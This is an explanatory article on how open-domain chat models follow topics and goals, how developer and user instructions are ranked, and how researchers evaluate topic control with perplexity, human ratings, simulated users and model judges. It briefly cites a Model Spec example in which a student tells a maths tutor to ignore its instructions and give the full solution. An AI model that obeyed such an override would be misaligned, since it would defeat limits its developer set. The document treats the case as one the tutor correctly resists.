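# Topic control and goal-following in open-domain dialogue models

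## What does it mean for a chat model to follow a topic or a goal?

An open-domain dialogue model is a language model that can chat about any subject, from football to a bad day at work. Topic control means making the subject of the model's replies match someone's choice, whether that person is the user, the developer of an app built around the model, or a researcher running an experiment. Goal-following is more demanding because the replies must move the conversation towards an intended outcome, such as a recommendation, a lesson or a finished plan.

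A chat model can write good sentences without being able to follow a topic or a goal. Its replies can be grammatical, true and sensible answers to the previous message while the conversation as a whole doesn't go where the user wanted.

### Conversation without a fixed task

Dialogue research has long distinguished task-oriented systems from open-domain ones. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2021) defines task-oriented systems as those that solve a specific problem in one domain, such as booking a cinema ticket or reserving a table. Open-domain systems chat without that restriction. In a flight-booking system, the topic is hardly ever in doubt, because the domain and the task are practically the same. The system needs a departure city, a destination and a date, and it asks for whichever is missing. Success is also easy to recognise, because the traveller either gets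 a ticket or doesn't. *Challenges in Building Intelligent Open-domain Dialog Systems* (2019) describes the difference in terms of reward, the score that a system tries to maximise. Both kinds of dialogue have a reward in principle, but the reward for completing a task is better defined and much easier to optimise than the reward for a good chat.

The line between task-oriented and open-domain dialogue was never clear. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) points out that one conversation can move smoothly between a task and small talk. *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots* (2023) argues that nobody has made clear what "domain" refers to, and that even people do not talk about everything in every setting. General-purpose assistants have blurred the line more. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes one example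 in which a user asks for flights and a hotel for a business trip to London and another in which a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, and the same assistant should handle both. "Open-domain" is therefore best taken to mean that the model was not built for a single subject or task, though a particular conversation with it may well have both a single subject and a task.

### What the model does, and what training changes

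A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write a reply, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply ends. Unless the designers add one, there is no separate component that stores the topic of the conversation. Anything that keeps a reply on topic has to do so through the next-token probabilities.

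The probabilities come from training, which *LLM Post-Training* (Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) divides into two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. A model that has gone through only this stage is called a base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model correctly continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, John McCain, a deadline in a law on internet gambling, an amendment to a treaty on plant varieties and some calendar facts about 2009. It kept going because it had been trained only to continue text, not to treat the opening words as a question.

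Training after pretraining is called post-training, and much of it is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses. According to Lambert, it teaches the model the question-and-answer format and provides the foundation for following instructions. Preference training uses judgments of responses instead of example responses. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the standard version, in which developers collect people's preferences between responses, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those preferences, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. This is useful because people can often recognise a better reply without being able to write down the rule that makes it better. Lambert sees this stage as largely about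 style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

Developers also use a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model for answers that a program can check and so suits mathematics and code. It is much harder to check whether a learner got useful practice out of a chat, which is probably why developers rely so heavily on examples and human judgment to train conversational behaviour.

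### The context and the system prompt

The context is the text that a model receives before it replies, including the earlier turns of the conversation. It is nearly all the memory an ordinary chat model has of the conversation. In *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025) describe current systems as stateless, meaning that the model processes the whole chat history afresh at each turn. This allowed them to use a single loaded model as both a Spanish tutor and the student, swapping one chat history for the other between turns.

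A goal that the user stated in the first message can shape the tenth reply only if that message, or some record of it, is still in the context. It usually is, but OpenAI warns that in very long ChatGPT conversations the software shortens the history, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and that the user may not know which parts remain in the context.

The context also includes labels showing who wrote what. OpenAI fine-tunes its models on conversations formatted as lists of messages, each with a source: OpenAI itself, the developer, the user, the assistant (the part the model plays) or a tool such as a search engine. The developer's instructions are called the system prompt. They come before the conversation, and the user often cannot see them. Terms vary slightly between companies. OpenAI uses "system" only for its own messages and calls the developer's instructions developer messages,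 while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls the developer an operator.

### Topic, goal and role

The topic is what the conversation is about, and the goal is what it should achieve. The role is who the model speaks as, such as a tutor, a waiter or a shop's sales agent. Instructions in real use tend to mix all three. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan's system prompt for a beginners' tutor sets a role (a language tutor acting as the student's dialogue partner) and a goal (the student should master the skills of the beginner level). It also requires simple grammar and vocabulary, corrections with explanations, and everything to be in Spanish. It hardly sets a topic, so the tutor may talk about the student's family or the weather, as long as the student practises.

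Suppose a user writes to a chat model, "I want to practise ordering food in Spanish. You be the waiter. I'm a beginner." The model answers, "¡Buenas tardes! ¿Qué quiere comer?" (Good afternoon, what would you like to eat?). The user tries, "Quiero una sopa fría. Is that gazpacho?" The model replies in English with a well-written paragraph, explaining that gazpacho comes from Andalusia and that the oldest versions had no tomato, and giving a recipe for four.

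That paragraph is accurate, answers the question, and stays near the topic, since the user brought up food. But the model has stopped playing the waiter, and the learner has nothing to say next in Spanish. A better reply would be "Sí, tenemos gazpacho. ¿Y para beber?" (Yes, we have gazpacho. And to drink?), which confirms the learner's guess in passing and asks a question the learner can answer in Spanish.

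Other replies would fail differently. If the waiter starts chatting in easy Spanish about the football on the bar's television, the model stays in role and the learner gets some Spanish practice, but the topic has changed and the learner is no longer practising how to order. If the waiter instead offers, still in Spanish, to choose for the customer and then recites a complete order of gazpacho, grilled squid and a glass of white wine, the reply is on topic and in role but useless, because the model has done the exercise for the learner. Checking only the subject of the replies would not catch this failure.

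Askell and Carlsmith describe this gap in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They distinguish a person's immediate desires (what they are asking for in this exchange) from their final goals (the objective behind the request). In the restaurant, the immediate desire is to know what a cold soup is called, and the final goal is to be able to order one. Askell and Carlsmith add that someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but that the case is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, as the Spanish learner did in the first message.

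A chat model can also infer too much about a user's goals. OpenAI wants its assistant to consider the user's long-term aims, but forbids it to pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor imply.

Research papers do not always distinguish topics from goals, which affects how their results should be read. In target-guided dialogue, the model leads the other speaker to a subject chosen beforehand. *A Survey on Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2023) says this "target" can be a keyword, an entity from a knowledge base or a conversational goal. *Target-Guided Open-Domain Conversation* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) uses single words, and counts a target as reached when either speaker mentions the word or a similar one. By that measure, a lecture on soup that mentioned gazpacho would count as a success if the target were "gazpacho". *Target-constrained Bidirectional Planning for Generation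 of Target-oriented Proactive Dialogue* (2024) pairs a topic with an action, such as recommending something related to it, which is closer to a goal in the everyday sense.

### What people ask of the model

The most basic requirement is to stay with the user's topic over several turns, including turns like "Is that gazpacho?" that could lead elsewhere. The model must also change topic when the user does. These requirements are hard to reconcile because a single message often does not show whether the user is asking a follow-up question or changing the subject. OpenAI acknowledges that this can be hard to tell. It advises leaning towards treating the earlier context as still relevant when that is plausible, and using common-sense cues such as the time between messages. That seems a reasonable default, though a user who has moved on may get another question about the old topic.

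Leading the user to a target is different because the model has to take the initiative. In Tang and colleagues' setup, the user picks the opening subject and does not know the target. In their example, the conversation starts with the user being tired and has to reach e-books. Each reply must follow naturally from what came before, but the model must also reach the target, and these aims compete. If the target is "cat" and the user has just said they went to a movie, asking whether they like cats reaches the target at once but is a bad reply. A model that produces only smooth replies may never reach the target. *Enhancing Target-Guided Proactive Dialogue Systems via Conversational Scenario Modeling and Intent-Keyword Bridging* (2026) notes that researchers have applied such systems to recommendation, emotional support and medical consultations.

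Finally, developers want the model to decline requests outside the limits they set. In one of OpenAI's examples, the developer describes the model as an agent for a recipe app, and a user asks for the latest sports news. The approved reply explains that the assistant deals with recipes and offers to find one. The developer never mentioned sport, but OpenAI reasons that the request goes against the spirit of the instructions, so the model has to infer the limit from a one-line description of its role. Askell and Carlsmith discuss a seemingly odd rule in an airline's customer service app, where the system prompt explicitly forbids discussing the current weather. They want the model to assume a plausible business reason, perhaps that customers would take a remark about the weather as a forecast of delays, and to tell the customer that it can't discuss the matter.

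A developer can also set a goal, which may require the model to refuse an on-topic request. OpenAI gives the example of a maths tutor instructed to offer hints but never the full solution. A student working on a problem about the dimensions of a garden tells the model to ignore its instructions and solve it step by step. The request is on the assigned subject, but the approved reply keeps guiding the student.

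### Who sets the topic, and why it matters for training

Halfway through the order, the learner in the restaurant example might type, "Do I need a visa for Spain?" The text of the conversation alone does not settle how the model should reply. In a general assistant, the user chose the topic and may change it, so the model should answer and perhaps offer to return to the meal. In an app whose developer has restricted the model to language practice, it should decline briefly and ask about dessert. If a researcher has given the model the hidden target "passport", the question happens to bring the conversation closer to that target, so the model should follow it up.

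OpenAI and Anthropic handle the first two cases with an order of authority. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a developer's instructions outrank a user's, and both rank below OpenAI's own. Between messages of equal rank, the later one wins, so a user can replace a topic they chose earlier but not one the developer set. Anthropic's scheme is similar but looser. Operators can confine Claude to their core use case, and users can adjust its behaviour within the limits the operator sets (Askell and Carlsmith).

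OpenAI replaced its 2025 rules on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI aims for models to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI still sets boundaries, developers direct applications inside them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

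These arrangements require different training examples. When the user sets the topic, ordinary conversations already contain much of what the model has to learn, since people often stay on a subject or change it, and a human judge can say whether a reply served the request. Ordinary conversations are less useful for teaching a model to follow a developer's limits, because they have no hidden third party whose instructions outrank the speaker's. A model that has learned only to satisfy the latest message will break those limits by giving the student the solution or telling the cook the football scores. It also needs examples in which the right reply doesn't give the user what they asked for.

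When research on hidden targets began, Tang and colleagues knew of no large public collection of conversations in which one speaker steered towards a set end. They adapted a collection of everyday chats between crowdworkers, with 8,939 conversations for training. The chats changed subject often, which made them useful for learning natural transitions, but the speakers had no set end in mind. The researchers therefore wrote a rule by hand to provide the direction.

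## How do researchers test whether a chatbot follows a topic?

Most tests of open-domain chatbots measure the overall quality of the conversation. Only a few measure whether the chatbot stayed on a chosen subject or reached a chosen goal. Much of the evidence about topic control still comes from the general tests, so it helps to know how they work and which failures they miss.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen before. It needs no human raters, only a collection of real conversations. For a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, the formula is

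$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where P is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The perplexity is then 4, the same as if the model had been guessing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better, and the minimum is 1, for a model that predicted every token with certainty. Two models' scores are comparable only if both divide text into the same tokens.

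Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, found that versions of Google's chatbot Meena with lower perplexity also got better ratings from people. However, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, found that the largest version of Facebook's chatbot Blender (also known as BlenderBot) had lower perplexity than a medium-sized one, but raters found the medium-sized one slightly more engaging.

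Perplexity would not test whether a model follows a topic even if it correlated perfectly with ratings. It measures how well a model predicts recorded conversations, and the people in those conversations change the subject freely. If someone in the test data switches from soup to football, a model that predicted more talk of soup scores worse.

Perplexity is more informative about goals when researchers compute it both with and without a description of the goal. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flipping the Dialogue* for a model they had trained to write the user's side of a conversation. On 8,011 conversations, its perplexity fell from 14.92 to 7.42 when they added a short summary of what the user wanted, so the model was clearly using the summary. This does not show that a whole conversation would reach the goal.

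### Ratings of replies and conversations

Adiwardana and colleagues designed the sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) as a human rating that would not reward empty replies. Crowdworkers first decide whether a reply makes sense, and reject it if it is confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. If it makes sense, they decide whether it is specific to the context. After "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" is sensible but not specific, because it would fit dozens of other remarks. An enthusiastic reply about Roger Federer is both sensible and specific. SSA is the average of the percentage of replies rated sensible and the percentage rated specific.

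To show why sensibleness alone was not enough, they made GenericBot, a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters judged 70% of its replies sensible, against 62% for DialoGPT, a chatbot model from Microsoft. But none of GenericBot's replies were specific, so its SSA is (70 + 0) / 2 = 35%. DialoGPT's replies were specific 39% of the time, so its SSA is (62 + 39) / 2, or 51% after rounding, which puts it above GenericBot, as common sense suggests.

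The ratings come from two kinds of test. In the static test, each chatbot replies once to each of 1,477 fixed snippets of conversation, one to three turns long. In the interactive test, crowdworkers chat with the bot for 14 to 28 turns and label its replies as they go. The bot opens with "Hi!", and nobody assigns a topic. Raters in the static test agreed 76% of the time on sensibleness and 66% on specificity, so a single label is weak evidence, though an average over many replies is steadier.

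A rater using Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) would catch a reply unrelated to the conversation, but might miss one that makes sense, is specific and still takes the conversation somewhere the user didn't want to go. For example, a lecture on gazpacho in the middle of a Spanish lesson would probably get full marks for both sensibleness and specificity.

Other tests compare whole conversations. In *ACUTE-EVAL*, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) proposed showing raters two conversations side by side and having them choose the better speaker. Scores out of four or five depend on how generous the rater is, and comparisons of single replies can't reveal that a chatbot keeps repeating itself. They also tried thirteen wordings of the question and kept those on which raters agreed most. Agreement reached 86.7% when raters were asked which speaker was more interesting, but only 69.6% when they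 were asked which was more boring. In a cheaper version called self-chat, the model plays both speakers and people judge the result.

Roller and colleagues used two of the questions, "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" and "Which speaker sounds more human?" A rater can answer both without knowing the intended topic, and these chats had no set topic.

On the first question, Blender scored almost as well as people. Roller and colleagues did not believe this result and criticized their own test. In chats of about 14 turns that begin with "Hi!", two strangers tend to get to know each other, and they rarely have time to discuss anything in depth. Blender often changed the subject, so it did not have to go deeper, and raters did not mark it down for this. The researchers suspected that it had learned the habit from training conversations in which crowdworkers introduced themselves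 to each other.

They also tried giving the model a topic before a self-chat, and saw no noticeable difference in the ratings. The model may have ignored the topic, or the raters may not have cared. Because the test can't distinguish these explanations, it is poorly suited to studying topic control. Doubling the length of the conversations to 28 turns did not significantly lower the ratings either. One of their suggestions was to keep the chats short but give the human speaker a topic or other instructions.

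### What people talk about when nobody sets a topic

Doğruöz and Skantze (2022), in *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*, examined what these unguided chats contained. They used a list of 39 "speech events", or kinds of conversation, such as making plans, gossiping or breaking bad news. Earlier researchers had compiled the list from the diaries of 48 students. Two annotators labelled 50 of the published conversations between people and Meena. Both chose small talk as the main label for 44 of them. They agreed on "joking around" for one, disagreed about three, and set two aside because the person seemed to be testing whether the partner was a machine.

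Of 50 conversations between two people who had also received no topic, 49 were small talk, so Meena was not the cause. People make small talk when their only instruction is to chat. Doğruöz and Skantze point out that in small talk, speakers can jump between subjects and a polite partner will overlook the odd incoherent remark. Small talk may also be a poor guide to what people want from these systems. For *What Makes a Good Conversation?* (2019), Clark, Doyle and colleagues interviewed 17 people, who described talking to software in almost purely practical terms.

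In a second study, one tester held 16 kinds of conversation with Blender and the same 16 with another person, who did not know which kind was coming. The tester was told to keep pursuing each conversation's purpose even if the replies stopped making sense. Ten judges, five for each pair of transcripts, then compared Blender with the human partner, believing that both were chatbots. They rated which partner was more coherent, which was more human-like and which they would prefer for a long conversation, on a scale from −3 (definitely Blender) to 3 (definitely the human).

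The judges strongly preferred the human. The median rating for coherence was 3 in 13 of the 16 kinds of conversation. Blender did best at persuasion, where the judges had no overall preference between it and the human as a partner for a long conversation. It came fairly close to the human in gossip.

In the transcripts, many of Blender's replies have some connection with the previous message, but the conversations make no progress towards what the tester proposed. In one, the tester suggested deciding together how to spend 1,000 dollars. Blender said it liked the idea and asked about hobbies. When the tester asked how to split the money, Blender suggested getting a cashier's cheque, and two replies later it was asking about pets and describing a cat named Mittens. In another, the tester offered to teach Blender a recipe for lentil soup. Blender accepted repeatedly, asked which soup was the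 tester's favourite, and finally said it didn't want the recipe.

This second study was a small pilot, and its only tester knew which partner was the bot. The judges also strongly preferred the human in small talk, where Blender had earlier seemed to match people. Giving Blender a purpose therefore can't explain the whole gap between this result and the earlier one, and the insistent tester or the choice of human partner may explain some of it. The count of speech events is firmer evidence, and it shows that scores from unguided chats mostly measure how well a bot makes small talk.

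### Measuring the topic or goal directly

A direct test needs a topic or goal fixed before the conversation starts. The simplest measure is the target success rate, the share of conversations that reach the target. Tang and colleagues gave the model 8 replies to reach the target word or a similar one. Similar words had to score above 0.9 on an automatic measure based on WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. The researchers also had people chat with each system, judge whether it had reached the target, and rate the smoothness of the conversation from 1 to 5. The five systems ranked in the same order on the automatic and human success rates.

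The success rate alone would not show whether a model reached its target awkwardly. In one example, the target was "listen". The user said they played a lot of sports, and the model's reply counted as a success even though it asked what kind of music and added "Listen to classical."

When the target is a broad subject rather than a word, researchers can use a topic classifier, a separate model that labels text by subject. For example, they ask for replies about science and report the share that the classifier labels as science. This test is easy to run and repeat, but it checks only the subject, so it would pass a lecture on gazpacho as a reply about food even if the lecture were a poor response to the user. Tests of whether a model stays within a developer's topic limits need different scoring because they include distractors (user messages that pull the conversation off the assigned topic),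 which the model should decline.

It is harder to score whether a chatbot follows a goal than whether it stays on a subject. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to do so with EYT-Bench, a test presented in *Enjoy Your Talk*. A language model plays a user with a personal profile and a one-sentence goal for the conversation. The chatbot under test replies for up to 10 turns, and another model judges the result. Testing 17 chatbots with 200 user profiles produced 3,400 conversations.

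EYT-Bench measures goal-following in two ways. At every turn, the chatbot must name the user's request and the need behind it (the "latent intent"), such as stress relief or validation. Scorers compare its answers with labels from the model playing the user. At the end, a judge reads the whole conversation and decides whether the chatbot helped the user reach the goal. The completion rate is the share of conversations that pass.

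The judge rated most of the chatbots similarly on qualities such as empathy, with nearly all scores falling within about half a point on a five-point scale. The chatbots differed much more in how accurately they named the latent intent. Gong and colleagues describe the gap as up to ninefold, but it was more than tenfold with the longer, free-text user profiles, where ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite was right 7.7% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 79.9%.

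The judge found that Seed-2.0-Lite completed 88.6% of the goals, compared with 78.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a low score at identifying latent intents doesn't show that it can't follow a user's goal. Random guessing among the eight possible intents would be right about 12.5% of the time, and a score below that suggests a problem with the labels or the answer format. The prompt printed in the paper lists only seven of the eight intents. With the longer profiles, most of the chatbots, including these two, also scored about the same whether they chose among eight, twelve or fifteen labels, which is odd if the scores reflect understanding.

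The completion rate is closer to what a user cares about, but it has weaknesses too. With the shorter profiles, 16 of the 17 chatbots scored 95% or more, so the test hardly separated them. With the longer profiles, scores ranged from 52.5% to 90%. The same Gemini model both simulated the user and judged the outcome, and people had not yet checked its completion scores. The test also includes a measure called "intent drift", which is the average mismatch between the chatbot's description of the user's intent and the correct one. It does not show whether a conversation gradually leaves its goal.

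### Models that play the user

EYT-Bench uses a user simulator because hiring people for thousands of conversations is slow and expensive, and different people would phrase the same request differently. According to *MirrorBench* (2026), early simulators followed hand-written agendas, while those built on language models talk more naturally but can be wordy, stop acting like the user and lose track of the user's goal.

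Researchers usually tell an assistant model to act as a user. Naous and colleagues argue that assistants are badly suited to this because they are trained to be helpful. For comparison, they built User LMs, which are trained to play the user. They took 343,951 real conversations with ChatGPT, had GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted, and trained base models to write the user's messages from that summary and the conversation so far.

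Their tests found that assistants playing users hardly ever ended a conversation. They also slipped back into helping. When the user's question was multiple-choice and the other speaker admitted to being stuck and asked for the answer, GPT-4o gave one in about 61% of cases, even though it was playing the person asking.

The most serious fault for research on topics was that assistants playing the user followed the other speaker to a new subject. In this test, the user asked a question, such as who sang a certain song, and the other speaker proposed talking about something else, such as unusual musical instruments. GPT-4o stuck to the user's question 71% of the time, and the larger User LM did so 95% of the time. If a simulated user accepts changes of subject, it won't object when a chatbot goes off topic, and the transcript will look like a pleasant conversation.

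The choice of user simulator can change the results considerably. On mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user, but 57.4% when the User LM did. Naous and colleagues attribute the drop to more realistic users. Some of it may instead have occurred because the User LM passed on less of the information in the task and often added its own demands.

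A larger comparison with real people was less favourable to User LMs. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks, then compared 31 simulators with them on behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the service. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to people, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The larger User LM scored 62.0, below GPT-4o and several other prompted assistants. Training on people's chats with ChatGPT may not have prepared it to imitate an airline customer. But the study did confirm the general complaint that simulated users are too cooperative, which made the tasks easier. They also rated the service more favourably than people did.

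*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the model that played the user moved success rates by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones, and they were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that a simulator that scores well on the existing checks may still not give useful feedback about the system under test. If two chatbots differ only slightly in simulated conversations, researchers therefore need to check the difference with people.

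### Models that judge the conversation

Most recent tests also use a language model as the judge. Researchers usually check such a judge with Cohen's kappa (κ), which measures agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Judge models do well when the question is narrow. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), where people had written a list of requirements for each reply, the best judge agreed with human graders with a kappa of 0.873. Different judge models also agree closely with each other on itemised checks. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.835 over 77,481 decisions, and no significant tendency for judges to favour models from their own family. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence, though, because they could share mistakes.

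Judges agree less with human raters on broader questions. In *ToolTurns* (2026), kappa with human raters was 0.68 for task success but 0.53 for dialogue quality. The rankings of models by quality and by success were also only weakly correlated, at 0.23. The judge in *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) reached 0.51 on the coherence of whole conversations, yet it ranked pairs of systems in the same order as people did 84.3% of the time, so a judge that is unreliable on a single conversation can still be useful for comparing systems over hundreds.

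A low kappa does not always mean the judge is bad. For one system in *ES-MemEval* (2026), kappa was only 0.19, although the judge and the human raters gave identical scores 86.7% of the time. The raters had given nearly everything high marks, and kappa tends to be low when scores vary little. People also disagree with each other. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a figure that two people comparing the same two responses make the same choice about 63% of the time when ties are allowed.

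EYT-Bench shows how much ratings can depend on the judge. When Gong and colleagues replaced their judge with a DeepSeek model on 46 conversations, the average empathy rating fell by 11 points out of 100. For individual chatbots, the change ranged from a fall of 61 points to a rise of 31. They report that the ranking held, which is hard to reconcile with such large changes. Ratings of whether the user had reached the goal changed by less than 2 points on average.

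For topic control, a model judge is most trustworthy when researchers give it the assigned topic and one reply and ask whether the reply stays within the topic. Researchers still need people to check a sample when the model makes a broader judgment, such as whether a 20-turn conversation served the user's purpose.

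## How well does a model trained only on raw text follow a topic?

A base model can often stay on topic for a few turns, and it can stay in a role after seeing one line of that role's dialogue. It is much worse at meeting users' goals. Both results are consistent with pretraining, which rewards predicting the next token.

### Why the model writes the likely continuation

During pretraining, software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it, written θ) to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible over a text of N tokens:

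$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so minimizing it lowers perplexity on the training text. The loss doesn't account for what anyone wants from the text. If someone on a forum asks to talk only about chess and the next person complains about their landlord, training on that exchange makes the model more likely to produce the complaint after the request.

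A useful way to think about the result is to suppose that every text belongs to some hidden type, such as a chess forum, an interview or an exam paper. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) writes the probability of the next token as a sum over these types:

$$P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) = \sum_{\tau} P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},\tau)\;P(\tau \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here τ is the hidden type. The first factor is the probability of the token in a text of that type, and the second is the probability of the type given the text so far. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to dialogue, with the hidden variable standing for the speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals. In effect, a good predictor averages over the kinds of conversation that the context might belong to, giving more weight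 to the more probable ones. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) shows that such behaviour arises when the training texts come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple statistical text generators. Real web text is far messier, so this account is an idealisation.

The idealisation does explain why base models continue an instruction instead of carrying it out. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives an example of this from a recent base model, Ministral 3 3B Base. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) lists four ways base models respond to a bare question: they repeat it, make up more questions, add background, or answer it in a way people don't find helpful. All four are plausible continuations of a question on a web page. For example, an exam paper follows one question with another.

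### An invented example with numbers

Suppose a user asks to discuss only chess, and the training text contained two kinds of thread that begin this way. In steady threads, people never leave chess. In wandering threads, each turn stays on chess with probability 0.8. These numbers are made up. If the model gives the steady kind a weight of 0.7, the chance that five turns in a row stay on chess is

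$$0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.8^5 \approx 0.80$$

Over twenty turns, the wandering threads contribute almost nothing, so the chance falls to about 0.70. If the weight on steady threads were 0.98, the chance would be about 0.99 over five turns and 0.98 over twenty.

The weight on steady threads also changes during the conversation. After five turns about chess, it rises from 0.7 to 0.7/0.798, or about 0.88, because many wandering threads would have left the subject by then. A single remark about the landlord reduces it to zero, because steady threads never contain such a remark. After that, the model continues the conversation as a wandering thread.

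Better prediction would not necessarily turn 0.7 into 0.98. If 30% of such threads wander and nothing in the opening shows which ones will, even the best predictor still gives staying on topic a weight of 0.7. A lower loss helps only when the context contains clues that a weaker model misses. A developer who wants 0.98 has to add clues to the context or train the model further on text in which people keep to such requests.

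### Training on conversations instead of web pages

Most pretraining text is not conversation, but Adiwardana and colleagues trained Meena, a model with 2.6 billion parameters (weights), only on conversations. Using 40 billion words of public social media conversation, it learned to predict each message from up to seven earlier ones. These conversations still count as raw text because nobody wrote or labelled them to train the model.

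Raters scored Meena on SSA, the average of the share of replies they found sensible and the share they found specific. Across versions of the model, perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA. The version with the lowest perplexity scored 72% in free conversation. Changing how it picked tokens raised this to 74%, and adding a rule that discards candidate replies repeating an earlier turn brought the full system to 79%. People chatting with each other scored 86%.

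Adiwardana and colleagues argue from this that lower perplexity alone may be enough to reach a human-level score. Meena's performance strengthens their case, because it beat chatbots that people had built by hand over many years, even though it had no component for planning or tracking the subject. Training on next-token loss also lowers perplexity directly, so nobody needs to work out what makes a conversation good first.

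The argument has gaps. Meena's developers acknowledge that it is unclear whether the trend continues at perplexities lower than Meena's. Seven of the 79 points came from choices about how to use the model's predictions, and even the 72% score without them depended on some selection. The software drew 20 candidate replies and kept the most probable one, which scored about 10 points higher than using a single draw. Nobody assigned a topic in these chats, so a human-level SSA would be little evidence of how well a model follows one.

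In one transcript, a user who felt low asked Meena for a lame joke, and it told several. The user then said they didn't want to hear any more, and Meena replied with another joke, then another. The researchers chose this conversation as a particularly bad case of repetition, from before they added a rule against it, but about a third of conversations with that version contained some repetition towards the end. After a page of jokes, another joke is a likely continuation, and the user's request to stop was only one line of evidence against it.

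Training on raw conversation also probably adds little once a model is large. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) compared two versions of Gopher, a large DeepMind model. One was given a prompt that set up a dialogue, and the other was fine-tuned on two-person dialogues filtered from web text, mostly in the style of interview transcripts. At each turn, people saw a reply from both versions and picked the better one. They chose the fine-tuned version 50% of the time when the conversation continued from the prompted version's replies, and 49% when it continued from the fine-tuned version's (both ±4 points). The prompt was apparently enough for the model to recognize the text as a dialogue.

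### LaMDA kept its role but often failed to help

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest comparison between a model trained only on raw text and the same model after further training. LaMDA, Google's successor to Meena, had up to 137 billion parameters. Google pretrained it on 1.56 trillion words, about half of them dialogue from public forums and the rest web pages, Wikipedia and documents about programming.

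The tuning began with crowdworkers, who held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA on any subject they liked. Other crowdworkers labelled each reply as sensible, specific or interesting, or as none of these. A further 8,000 conversations received labels for safety. The researchers trained LaMDA to predict the labels, then used its predictions to pick out 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million turns of its own pretraining dialogue, and trained it to write replies like those. In use, the tuned model writes several candidates, drops any that it rates as unsafe, and ranks the rest by

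$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

Finally, the researchers taught it to check its claims with a search system, a calculator and a translator. All the human-labelled data came to less than 0.001% of the pretraining data.

In a test of role-playing, the pretrained model and the tuned model each played Mount Everest, teaching facts about itself, and a music recommender. Both models received the same opening. For Everest, this was one line in which the mountain introduced itself and invited questions. Crowdworkers chatted with each version, for 600 turns in all, and other crowdworkers judged every reply. A reply was role-consistent if it looked like something a speaker in that role would say, and helpful if the information was correct and the rater found it useful.

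| Role | Model | Role-consistent | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Everest | Pretrained only | 85% | 18% |
| Mount Everest | Tuned | 91% | 65% |
| Music recommender | Pretrained only | 84% | 31% |
| Music recommender | Tuned | 89% | 57% |

The pretrained model stayed in role nearly as well as the tuned one but was far less helpful. When a user asked the pretrained model, playing Mount Everest, how tall it was, it said it was the highest peak on Earth and added, "You are probably not worthy of such information yet." The reply was believable for the character but didn't give the height. The tuned model said it was over 29,000 feet.

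Some of the gap in helpfulness comes from access to search rather than goal-following. Only the tuned model could search, and raters marked a reply as unhelpful if it contained a broken link or a fact they couldn't verify. That probably hurt the pretrained Everest most, because its only task was to state facts. The researchers did not run the role test on a tuned model without search, so it is unknown how much of the 47-point difference would remain.

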